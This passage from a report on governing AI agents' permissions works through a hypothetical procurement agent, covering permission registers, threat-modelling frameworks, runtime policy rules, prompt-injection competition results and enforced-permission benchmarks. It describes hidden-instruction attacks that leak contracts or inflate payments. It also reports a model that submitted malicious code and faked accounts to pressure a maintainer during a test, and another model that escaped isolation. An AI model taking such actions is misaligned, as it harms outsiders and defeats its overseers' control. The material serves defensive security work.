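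3. A retrieval agent opens the first two but has no access to the committee's workspace, where the memo describes a possible future liability.
4. A fourth participant, a synthesis agent, combines the material and sends a summary to the analyst.

The system correctly withholds the memo. But if the summary does not mention the omission, the analyst may assume it is complete and misjudge the company's value. The synthesis agent should report that a source was unavailable if the analyst is allowed to know the source exists.

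A summary that combines several documents can disclose something the analyst has no right to know, even when each agent had the right to open its own files. Tallam regards this problem as unsolved in general. An organisation can forbid particular combinations and record which sources contributed to a result, but someone must first anticipate which combinations are dangerous.

A system can check the buyer's authority when the task begins, at each access, or before it delivers the result. Tallam leaves the choice to each organisation but considers checking at each access the better default. This is clearly better for payments, because the buyer's authority can change after an early check, and a late check can't stop a payment that has already been made.

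Tallam also found faults of this kind in a working business AI platform, with no attacker involved. When the platform failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it silently gave the session broader access. Another part of the platform reported that it had set up the workspace's restrictions when it had not, so the audit record described a delegation that never took effect. The engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail whenever the restriction failed. These bugs were in one system, so we can't tell much from them about how common the problem is, but they show that software may not enforce an entry in the register even when the entry is correct.

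### What NIST's work and Entra cover

No single standard handles the whole life of a permission. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues at NIST list several existing ones that could each do part of the job:

- OAuth issues tokens that give software limited access to a system. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, already relies on it.
- OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and carries information about who has signed in and what they have agreed to.
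- SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity, so that a receiving system can check which program is calling.
- SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems, which could help when an organisation has to revoke an agent everywhere at once.
- Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources and policies as a graph. It supports delegation and can change permissions in response to events.

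These standards provide ways to enforce access decisions, but not to determine whether the procurement agent still needs to pay invoices. Much is also unsettled on the technical side. NIST's questions to industry include how to issue and revoke agents' keys, whether an agent's identity should last beyond one task, and how authorisation should change when an agent gains a new tool.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses during a comment period from 5 February to 2 April 2026, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. The abstract still described the demonstration project as planned. NIST intends to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. Until then, companies have to rely mostly on vendors' documentation.

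Entra's Conditional Access policies decide whether an account can get a token for a resource. Entra Diff records a clarification that policies aimed at agent identities do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra then evaluates the user. The agent still needs delegated permissions of its own. But the policy that blocks the procurement agent at night may not block it when it is working for the buyer, so the administrator would need to test the agent both with and without a signed-in user.

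Microsoft says the activity logs for Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 data, also do not distinguish agents from other kinds of identity. They record an agent's request as coming from an application, or from a user if the agent has a user account. Investigators have to match these entries with separate sign-in logs to find out which came from agents.

### Agents that do not fit the routine

Employees sometimes set up agents without submitting a request. One might build an agent and connect it to the purchasing mailbox through their own login. A system that rejects unregistered agents will still accept it, because the credential belongs to a registered employee. Searching for such agents helps, but banning all agents may make them harder to find. Microsoft cautions that blocking all agent identities can push teams towards less transparent application accounts.

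A quick registration route with very limited permissions is probably better. If nobody specifies a sponsor, Microsoft assigns the role to the person who creates the agent, at least when that person is signed in for the request. This gives a small experiment an owner from the start. Before the agent can send email or spend money, the creator's department should have to appoint a business owner and apply for the extra permissions.

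A vendor and its customer share control of the vendor's agent. For example, a supplier of purchasing software may control the agent's model, instructions and updates, while the customer controls access to its accounting system. The customer still needs its own business owner to decide whether the agent is worth using, and a technical owner who can cut off access without waiting for the vendor. It should also ask the vendor for notice of new tools or models, since these could make an old approval meaningless. Microsoft says Entra can give identities to agents from some outside platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock and the automation tool n8n. These identities help the customer track and limit the agents but do not give it control of the vendor's code.

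According to Entra Diff, disabling a shared blueprint globally can stop related agents in other organisations, so a vendor reacting to a security problem could halt its customers' purchasing without warning. If a supplier runs an agent on its own systems and that agent only sends messages to the company's procurement agent, it needs no permissions inside the company. The company should treat its messages like email from any outsider. NIST's initial project does not cover external agents from untrusted sources.

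Some agents exist for only a few minutes. The procurement agent might create one sub-agent for each of 300 invoices and delete them all the same morning. A quarterly review would miss these sub-agents, so the owners have to approve the template used to create them, and the log has to record each sub-agent's template, parent agent, user and task. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, recommends short-lived identities with permissions for one task instead of the user's full rights.

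Templates make this manageable, but they also spread mistakes. In Entra, administrators can list the permissions that agents inherit from their blueprint, or let agents inherit everything available for a given application. With the second option, a permission added to the blueprint later reaches every agent made from it. Microsoft advises starting with a short list. Any change to a blueprint's permissions should need the same approval as making that change to each agent separately.

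The sources disagree about how much organisations should rely on agents to approve each other's work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add human approval when the stakes are high. Gekker and colleagues think organisations should rely less on agents reviewing agents. Requiring two people to approve a payment works because they know different things and tend to make different mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data may both accept the same forged invoice, or both follow an instruction hidden in it.

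Gekker and colleagues offer no measurements here, and some of them work for companies that sell security or oversight services for AI, but their argument is persuasive for payments. A second agent may catch some errors, but its approval should not count as a second signature. It would be safer for the accounting system to compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and for a person to approve unusual or large payments.

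### Whether reviews can keep pace

A company with 200 agents and 15 permissions for each would have 3,000 rows in its register. Reviewing every row each quarter would mean 12,000 reviews a year. At five minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or more than half of one employee's working year. The company could staff that, but five minutes is barely enough to understand a payment permission, and reviewers with thousands of rows to check would be likely to approve them by reflex, as South expects users to do when agents ask them too often.

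Tools are only starting to help organisations check whether agents are still in use. In May, a user asked in a Microsoft forum's event thread (Emily_Perina, 2026) whether a policy could make people periodically confirm that they still used their agents. Lou Adesida of Microsoft replied that these reviews were still manual and that the company planned more automation. Microsoft has since documented a preview of policies for periodic reconfirmation.

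Supporters of automatic controls can reply that many permissions need no reviewer. An expiry date takes effect even if everybody forgets it, and a $5,000 limit applies to every payment the agent makes. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a stricter control called just-in-time provisioning, in which software grants access when a task needs it and removes it when the task ends, so the agent has no standing permissions to review.

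Setting permissions to expire deals with forgotten ones and is the best answer for short-lived sub-agents, but it works less well for permissions that an agent uses every day. If the procurement agent stops whenever its payment permission expires, the head of purchasing will probably renew it automatically or ask for a longer period. Somebody also has to choose the original limit. If they choose $100,000 when $20,000 would do, the software will still enforce the higher limit.

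Inactivity rules have the same weakness, because they remove abandoned agents but not the unused permissions of active ones. Microsoft's preview policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to Entra Diff. An agent that reads contracts every morning counts as active, even if it has not used its payment permission for a year. An agent that an attacker is using also counts as active, so the policy would not disable it.

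Expiry can also be too slow, because a credential issued for a fixed time can stay valid after someone revokes the underlying permission. Tallam reports an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin in which the number of unauthorised actions can grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's remaining life. An agent that approves one payment a second could approve 600 more after revocation if its credential had ten minutes left. A credential limited to ten uses would allow at most ten, however fast the agent worked. Parakhin found that limiting uses reduced unauthorised actions 120-fold compared with timed expiry.

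A company could therefore let low-risk permissions expire without a meeting, which would leave its reviewers with fewer, harder cases. For the procurement agent, reviewers should look at any increase in the payment limit, any new tool that can reach the accounting system, and each renewal of the payment permission. Reviewing the payment records for half an hour before 31 December would be more useful than a five-minute glance at every row in the register.

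## How to threat-model an agent and when to do it again

A threat model covers what an attacker could do with the procurement agent's permissions, and what would happen if a supplier's invoice contained hidden instructions. Payment records can't show this because they only cover what the agent has already done. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend making the threat model while the organisation is still planning to deploy the agent. A dangerous permission is easy to remove at that stage because nobody depends on the agent yet.

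### The procedure

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a guide based on material from the software-security foundation OWASP, divides the work into ten phases. A small team can condense them into six steps:

1. Draw the system and mark its trust boundaries, which are the points where data or instructions pass between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees.
2. List the agent's tools and the data it can reach.
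3. List the people who might attack it, and the accidents that could happen without them.
4. Trace paths from each starting point to an actual loss.
5. Choose controls that break those paths.
6. Record the risk that remains and the person who accepts it.

The drawing for the procurement agent would show the model, the harness, the contract repository, the purchasing mailbox and the accounting system. It would also show connected tools, such as one that extracts text from scanned invoices, and the employees and suppliers who send the agent messages. One trust boundary lies between the mailbox and the model, because outsiders write what arrives there. Another lies between the model and the accounting system. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must check before anything runs.

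The list of data should include what the agent stores as well as the files it opens. If the agent saves the prices from a supplier's contract in its memory in March and loses access to the contract in April, it still has the prices.

Dehghantanha describes five kinds of adversary: an outsider who sends the agent messages, someone who controls content it reads, someone who tampers with software it depends on, an insider, and someone who has taken over a connected service. A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice is an example of the second kind.

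A list of adversaries leaves out accidents, so the six agencies suggest also using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid and asks how each command in the system could cause one. For the command "approve this payment", the analyst would ask what happens if the agent fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, or gives it at the wrong time. The possible results include late payments, duplicate payments and payments for goods that never arrived, all of which can happen without an attacker.

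Dehghantanha draws the paths to loss as a graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the model has read the supplier's text". Each arrow shows the technique that leads to the next state and the conditions it needs. A control blocks one of these steps. Each path should continue until somebody loses something. Prompt injection is only the start of a path, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction but can't pay, send or delete anything will do little harm.

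### What the standard lists contribute

A team that lists threats from memory may miss ones it doesn't already know. Four published aids can help, though they sort threats differently.

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers usually go through the drawing and ask which of the six could affect each part. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it doesn't cover poisoned training data, unpredictable decisions or interactions between agents. Huang created a competing framework, MAESTRO, and so has an interest in finding gaps. According to the security firm Bishop Fox, an agent also fits badly into a drawing that gives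 each part one role, because it can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. STRIDE is still useful for the procurement agent, because most of what the company could lose through it is ordinary. A confused deputy, for example, is a case of elevation of privilege.

ATLAS is a public knowledge base of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It groups them by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage, such as getting in or taking data out. Its maintainer, the US research organisation MITRE (2026), used it to analyse attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks across its users' systems. In one demonstration, a malicious web page led the agent to run a script that planted instructions in its future prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it commands. MITRE's analysis lists mitigations and, for most techniques, shows whether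 researchers have demonstrated them or attackers have used them in practice. For three techniques, including one that changes the agent's own configuration, the mitigation was "Still Under Investigation", so a threat listed in ATLAS may not have a known mitigation.

OWASP's list for agents is shorter and easier to use in a meeting. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe these ten risks:

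- **Agent goal hijack:** hidden text gives the agent a different aim.
- **Tool misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
- **Identity and privilege abuse:** leaked credentials let an agent act far outside its intended scope.
- **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** someone poisons a component the agent loads.
- **Unexpected code execution:** text that the agent processes ends up running as code.
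- **Memory and context poisoning:** false information stays in the agent's memory and changes its later behaviour.
- **Insecure communication between agents:** forged messages misdirect other agents.
- **Cascading failures:** one false signal spreads through automated systems.
- **Exploitation of human trust:** a confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action.
- **Rogue agents:** an agent conceals what it is doing or pursues aims of its own.

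The risk of misplaced human trust is the most useful addition to STRIDE for the procurement agent. If the agent writes a persuasive note supporting a bad invoice, a manager may approve the invoice, and STRIDE does not clearly describe that kind of failure. OWASP (2025) presents its list of ten risks as a starting point, so a team that has discussed all ten may still have missed some.

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and other software. The team looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to corrupt the agent's data, which then damages the next version of the model.

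The table shows where two of the procurement agent's possible losses fit in each scheme.

| Aid | What it sorts by | Contract leaked through a hidden instruction | Invoice paid twice by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Kind of security failure | Information disclosure | No clear place |
| ATLAS | Attacker's aim and method | Prompt injection, then exfiltration through an agent's tool | No place, because there is no attacker |
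| OWASP list | Kind of risk in an agent | Goal hijack and tool misuse | Possibly tool misuse |
| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | Data operations and agent ecosystem | Agent frameworks, if the harness caused it |

Even people using the same scheme can put the same threat in different categories. Huang puts tool misuse in the agent ecosystem layer, while *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* puts it in agent frameworks. We would therefore learn little from comparing how many threats two companies found in each category.

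There is little evidence about which aid works best. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent they had built. This shows that the method is usable, but not that it would outperform the others elsewhere. For a single purchasing agent, it would be sensible to start the discussion with the OWASP list, look up the most serious paths in ATLAS and use STPA for accidents. MAESTRO's layers are more useful to a company that runs its own models and infrastructure.

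### Why judging single actions is not enough

As Tallam pointed out, a system that checks one request at a time can miss a leak made up of permitted steps. The procurement agent, for example, could open one supplier's contract and email it to a competitor in the supplier directory. It needs to open contracts to check invoices, and to email suppliers to ask about mistakes, so the company needs a rule that stops the agent from emailing a supplier after opening another supplier's contract in the same task.

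Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, provide a formal way to write such rules. They call everything an agent does on a task its execution path:

P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each step s has an input, an output and one of three types. A call to the language model is stochastic, because the same request can produce different outputs. A call to a tool with a fixed format, such as the contract repository, is deterministic. Handing work to another agent is composite, because that agent produces its own path.

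Before each action, software outside the agent checks the organisation's rules. Each rule j is a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s⋆, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent and its registered details, Pᵢ is the path so far, s⋆ is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must give the same result so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

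Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if it may not, ignoring the path and the shared record. A written instruction to the model makes a bad path less likely but doesn't block it, so it isn't a rule in this sense.

One of the paper's example rules scores the risk of a leak. The system labels each tool step with the sensitivity of its data. When the agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the score is the highest sensitivity the agent has encountered so far divided by the maximum on the scale. If a contract rates 3 out of 5, an email sent after the agent opens it scores 0.6, while the same email sent before the agent opens any sensitive file scores 0. The shared record is necessary when one agent reads the contract and another sends the email, because neither agent's path contains the whole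 leak.

The system combines the scores from all m rules into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₘ)

If the leak rule gives 0.6 and another rule gives 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68. Depending on thresholds the organisation sets, the system allows the action, pauses it for a hint or human approval, or blocks it and ends the task. Tallam includes gentler responses, such as changing the action. For example, a system could remove the attachment and send the email.

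Across all its agents, the organisation tries to get as much useful work done as it can while keeping expected violations within a risk budget, B. A budget of 0.1 means it tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks completing at any moment. Usefulness matters in this goal because an organisation that cared only about violations could block everything.

Multiplying the scores treats the rules as independent. If two rules both give 0.6 because of the same contract, the combined score rises to 0.84, although the email is no more dangerous than if only one rule had applied. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low-scoring rules could together block an action that none would block alone.

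The paper's measure for a whole task is the score at its last step, so it can miss an earlier leak. Suppose the system lets the agent email a contract outside the organisation, and the agent then finishes by updating an internal log. The leak rule gives the log update a 0 because it sends nothing outside, so the whole task scores 0 despite the leak. An organisation could fix this by using the highest score from any step. The example rule on human approval has a similar gap, since it only requires an approval somewhere earlier in the path. Approval for one email would also satisfy the rule for later emails, unless each approval applies to a single message.

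The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors work at Kyvvu, which develops this kind of software. Kyvvu's system treats the scores as measures of severity because nobody yet has enough labelled records to turn them into reliable probabilities, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a leak. This is less of a problem because Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to be simple yes-or-no conditions, like the rule about competing suppliers.

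### The procurement agent's threat model

The three paths below stay within the limits in the permission register, and each ends in a different kind of loss.

**Contract leak.** A supplier hides text in an invoice asking for a competitor's current contract "for reference". The agent reads the invoice, opens the contract and emails it to the supplier, whose address is in the directory. The supplier learns its competitor's prices, and the competitor may sue. The security company Zenity describes the general technique, in which an attacker gets an agent to send out sensitive data as part of an action that looks legitimate.

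**Inflated invoices.** An attacker controls a small supplier whose bank account is already on file, and compromises the tool that extracts text from invoices. The tool reports that three inflated invoices match their purchase orders. When a manager asks the agent to pay the month's bills, the agent approves all three, for $50,000 each.

**Duplicate payments.** The accounting system pays an invoice, but its confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent treats the payment as failed and submits it again.

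The table gives illustrative frequencies and losses, along with the effect of one control on each path.

| Path | Expected loss without the control | Control | Expected loss with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract leak | Once in 20 years × $400,000 = $20,000 a year | The agent cannot email a supplier after opening another supplier's contract in the same task | Once in 100 years × $400,000 = $4,000 a year |
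| Inflated invoices | Once in 10 years × $150,000 = $15,000 a year | The accounting system compares the invoice with the order and delivery record itself | Once in 50 years × $150,000 = $3,000 a year |
| Duplicate payments | 12 times a year × $2,000 = $24,000 a year | The accounting system rejects an invoice number it has already paid | Once a year × $2,000 = $2,000 a year |

On these figures, the company should deal with duplicate payments first, because they cost the most in an average year and are probably the cheapest to control. But the yearly average doesn't show that a single contract leak would cost as much as 200 duplicate payments, and a small company might not survive it.

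The frequencies of the two attacks are also much less certain. A company can count its duplicate payments, but it has to guess how often a supplier will try to steal a contract. If it were once in five years, the leak would cost $80,000 a year and move to the top of the list. The team should write down a range of frequencies and check whether the order of priorities changes within it. Experiments on how often hidden instructions succeed can narrow the range, although they don't show how often anyone will try.

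None of the three controls depends on the model detecting an attack, but each leaves some risk. The agent might save a contract's prices in memory during one task and reveal them in another. An employee could record a delivery that never happened, and a supplier might send the same bill under a new number.

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* calls for a named owner for every risk that the organisation accepts or postpones, and for some of those owners to be non-technical. For the procurement agent, the risk owner would be the head of purchasing, who is the agent's business owner. The record should give the reason for accepting the risk, the date of the next review and the events that would reopen the decision.

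### When to do it again

"Periodic" should mean on scheduled dates, or sooner if any of a list of events occurs. The same guide recommends reviewing critical remaining risks every month, high ones every quarter, medium ones every six months and low ones every year. It also recommends scheduling a review of the threat model at least every quarter.

Because agents also change between those dates, the table lists five events that should trigger a new review.

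| Trigger | Example for the procurement agent | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It gains web search | The drawing, and every path that could pass through the tool |
| Changed model | The vendor replaces the model | Tests of any control that relies on the model's behaviour |
| New data | It can read former suppliers' contracts | The list of data, and the paths that end in a leak |
| More autonomy | It starts paying small bills at night without a request | Every path that a person used to be able to interrupt |
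| Incident or near miss | A duplicate payment gets through | That path, its estimated frequency, and other paths that rely on the same control |

New tools matter so much because the number of possible sequences grows faster than the number of tools. With n tools, there are n × (n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools. Going from eight tools to twelve therefore raises the number of pairs from 56 to 132. Order matters because reading a contract and then sending an email can leak the contract, while sending the email first cannot. The number of sequences of three different tools rises even faster, from 336 to 1,320.

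Most pairs of tools are harmless, so the team doesn't need to study them all. It can mark the tools that read sensitive data and those that send data outside the company. If four of the twelve tools read sensitive data and three others send data out, only 12 pairs need a close look for leaks. The team can find the pairs that risk fraud in the same way, by marking the tools that read outsiders' text and those that spend money.

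Triggers work only if someone notices the change. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash of each agent's definition. The hash is a short code that changes whenever the definition does. If it no longer matches at the start of a task, the system rejects the agent until someone registers the new version. The organisation could require an updated threat model at that point. The hash would change if someone rewrote an instruction or added a tool, but not if someone added files to a repository the agent could already read. It also might not change if the vendor supplied a new model under the old name.

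The lists of threats change too. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and that ATLAS now comes out monthly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for peer review in June, has ten layers, up from seven in the original. A company doesn't need to redo its threat model every month. Someone on the security team could read the ATLAS changes and reopen the model only if a new technique applies to one of the company's agents.

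All these intervals are recommendations, and none of these publications gives the schedule a named company follows for threat-modelling its own agents. MITRE's monthly schedule is for updating ATLAS. Many companies may not have a schedule at all. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that security teams keep describing agents that are already in production without threat models.

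### What a threat model can miss

A team can trace only the paths it has thought of. The six agencies warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences, and that the agencies' recommended threat lists may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to favour reversible actions. This is a good reason to include some controls that don't depend on a particular path, such as a daily cap on the procurement agent's total payments, which would limit the loss from a fraud the team hadn't imagined.

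Rules over sequences of steps can also miss violations. If the agent can write and run code, a whole script may count as one step, and the rules would miss a leak inside it. An agent could also learn to keep each step below the threshold and still reach a forbidden result. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents would not do this, but called the assumption fragile. That assumption looks weaker since OpenAI's research model escaped its isolation in July.

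A vendor can change its agent without notice, and the customer often can't inspect the code. In that case, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* recommends treating the vendor's controls as planned, not implemented, unless an attestation or an outside audit shows they exist. Some vendors provide only logs, which let the customer detect a bad action but not prevent it. The customer should therefore put its most important controls in systems it runs itself. All three controls on the procurement agent could work this way if the company's own repository and mail systems enforced the rule on contracts.

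A team may also write a threat model only because a form requires one. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that without a shared vocabulary, teams overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But a shared vocabulary can also make box-ticking easier, since a team can write "mitigated" beside all ten OWASP risks in a few minutes. A reviewer could ask which permissions the team removed or which controls it added because of the threat model. If there were none, the team probably learned little from it. The reviewer could also test one of the attack paths by sending the procurement agent a harmless invoice with a hidden request for a dummy contract and checking whether the agent emails the contract.

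## What experiments show about permissions, instructions and approval

Researchers have run hundreds of thousands of tests in which an AI agent is given content, such as an invoice, that contains a hidden request. A company that runs one such test on its procurement agent learns only how the agent responded that time. Researchers have also tested enforced permissions, human approvers and threat models, but on a much smaller scale.

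### Whether agents keep to their instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on one of the largest tests, a public competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through text hidden in emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

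The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools for jobs such as finance and e-commerce (4.8%) than against agents that wrote code (2.5%).

An attacker can try more than once, and even at a success rate of 0.5%, 100 independent attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. The competitors kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate and eventually beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

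These rates help check the procurement agent's threat model, in which a contract leak is expected once in 20 years. That estimate implies about one attempt a year if 5% of attempts succeed, or about ten if 0.5% do. The head of purchasing may have some idea which is closer, since suppliers who would try this are probably rare.

The rates are rough, however. The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so they had more information than a dishonest supplier would. The models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Some of those companies also sponsored the competition and had employees who co-wrote the paper, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

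An earlier competition, which Zou and colleagues described in 2025, covered agents that use tools but not agents that write code or operate a computer screen. It also didn't require attackers to hide what they had done. In both competitions, a model's resistance to attack depended more on its family and training than on its general ability, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

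Tests with real tools have also produced worrying results, which matters because simulated tools might make agents careless. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test of four models against 50 attempts to hijack an agent's permissions. Attack success was consistently high, and the researchers concluded that the models had only basic security awareness.

### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

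An agent can also break its limits when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cyber security exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

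In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed that run with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added facts to the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task. These additions stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

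After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But after 16 additions, it still attacked in every run.

An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Instructions therefore change what an agent does, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a control that protects money. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban might also have worked better in the model's original instructions, where a company would normally put it.

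The company should therefore tell the procurement agent not to send the contract to anyone, because calling the contract confidential does not state that ban. The company's mail system should also enforce it.

Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a stated target, to see whether they would attack anyone else. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

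| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason for not trying |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
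| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might behave worse where the attack is easier, for example where it already has the permissions it needs.

The newer Claude models had low rates, but they also more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra had a different problem, stating in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. The researchers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and they make no claim about work other than security exercises.

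### What enforced permissions stop, and what they cost

Permissions enforced outside the model should work even when an attack fools the model. Most tests of this idea use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and hides attacks in the data the agent reads. AgentDojo measures completed tasks as well as successful attacks, so a system that blocks everything scores badly.

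Progent and CaMeL, both from 2025, are the usual starting points. Progent lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may use and how. CaMeL, as Tallam describes it, works out the steps of a task from the user's own request, so that text from an untrusted source cannot change them. Debenedetti and colleagues, who built CaMeL, reported that an agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. If the procurement agent's completion rate fell by the same seven percentage points, staff would have to handle about 70 more invoices in every 1,000. That extra work would be reasonable for an agent that can approve $100,000 payments, but perhaps not for one that only sorts the mail.

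In later tests, researchers have tried to separate the effect of enforcement from that of the model's behaviour. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (November 2026) described running an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that gave the agent access only to the functions each task needed. The model saw the full list of functions in both this run and the comparison run, so the fall in successful attacks must have come from the kernel, not from hiding functions from the model.

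*Bounded Agents* (August 2026) describes a harsher test. After the agent's first legitimate action, the researchers inserted the attacker's chosen action themselves, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This is the right test for a permission system because the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists persuasion.

The same researchers measured completed tasks both with the system refusing every action that needed a person's approval and with a simulated person approving those actions. A company should ask a vendor for both figures, since an agent that relies on approvals to do well will complete far fewer tasks when nobody is available to give them, such as at night.

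Checking permissions takes very little computing time. Tallam measured single-digit microseconds per decision in a prototype, but tested only the policy engine, not a working agent. The larger burdens are the useful work that rules block by mistake and the effort of writing rules that avoid such mistakes.

Some of this evidence is also indirect or hard to verify. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (September 2026) warns that a single run of a language model is not a measurement, because results vary between runs. But its full benchmark relies partly on a model of how agents behave instead of live runs, so the results depend on the designers' assumptions. The request-level results behind *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), which tests enforcement layer by layer, were not yet public in November, so others could not check them.

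A more basic problem with restricting an agent to the functions it needs is that those functions may be enough to do harm. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the harmful action was always close to the agent's normal work. One attack made an email assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, so removing unnecessary functions would not have prevented the attack. The procurement agent's payment limits and its rule about competing suppliers are meant for cases like this.

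### Whether people catch what agents get wrong

Companies often rely on a person to stop the harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with the help of agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than other people in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to what it produced.

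Explicit requests for approval may not make people more careful than those participants, who were working with an agent but not formally approving its actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), one group wrote rules in advance that allowed a type of action, banned it, or made the agent ask each time. This group blocked fewer unwanted actions than two comparison groups, although only one of the differences was statistically reliable. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 had run automatically.

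The rules reduced the number of requests, but people approved a larger share of the unwanted actions they saw, even though they should have had more attention for each request. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that people who have written a rule feel they have already done the careful part. The experiment also found that some categories of action contained both necessary and unwanted actions, so no single rule would have been right for the whole category.

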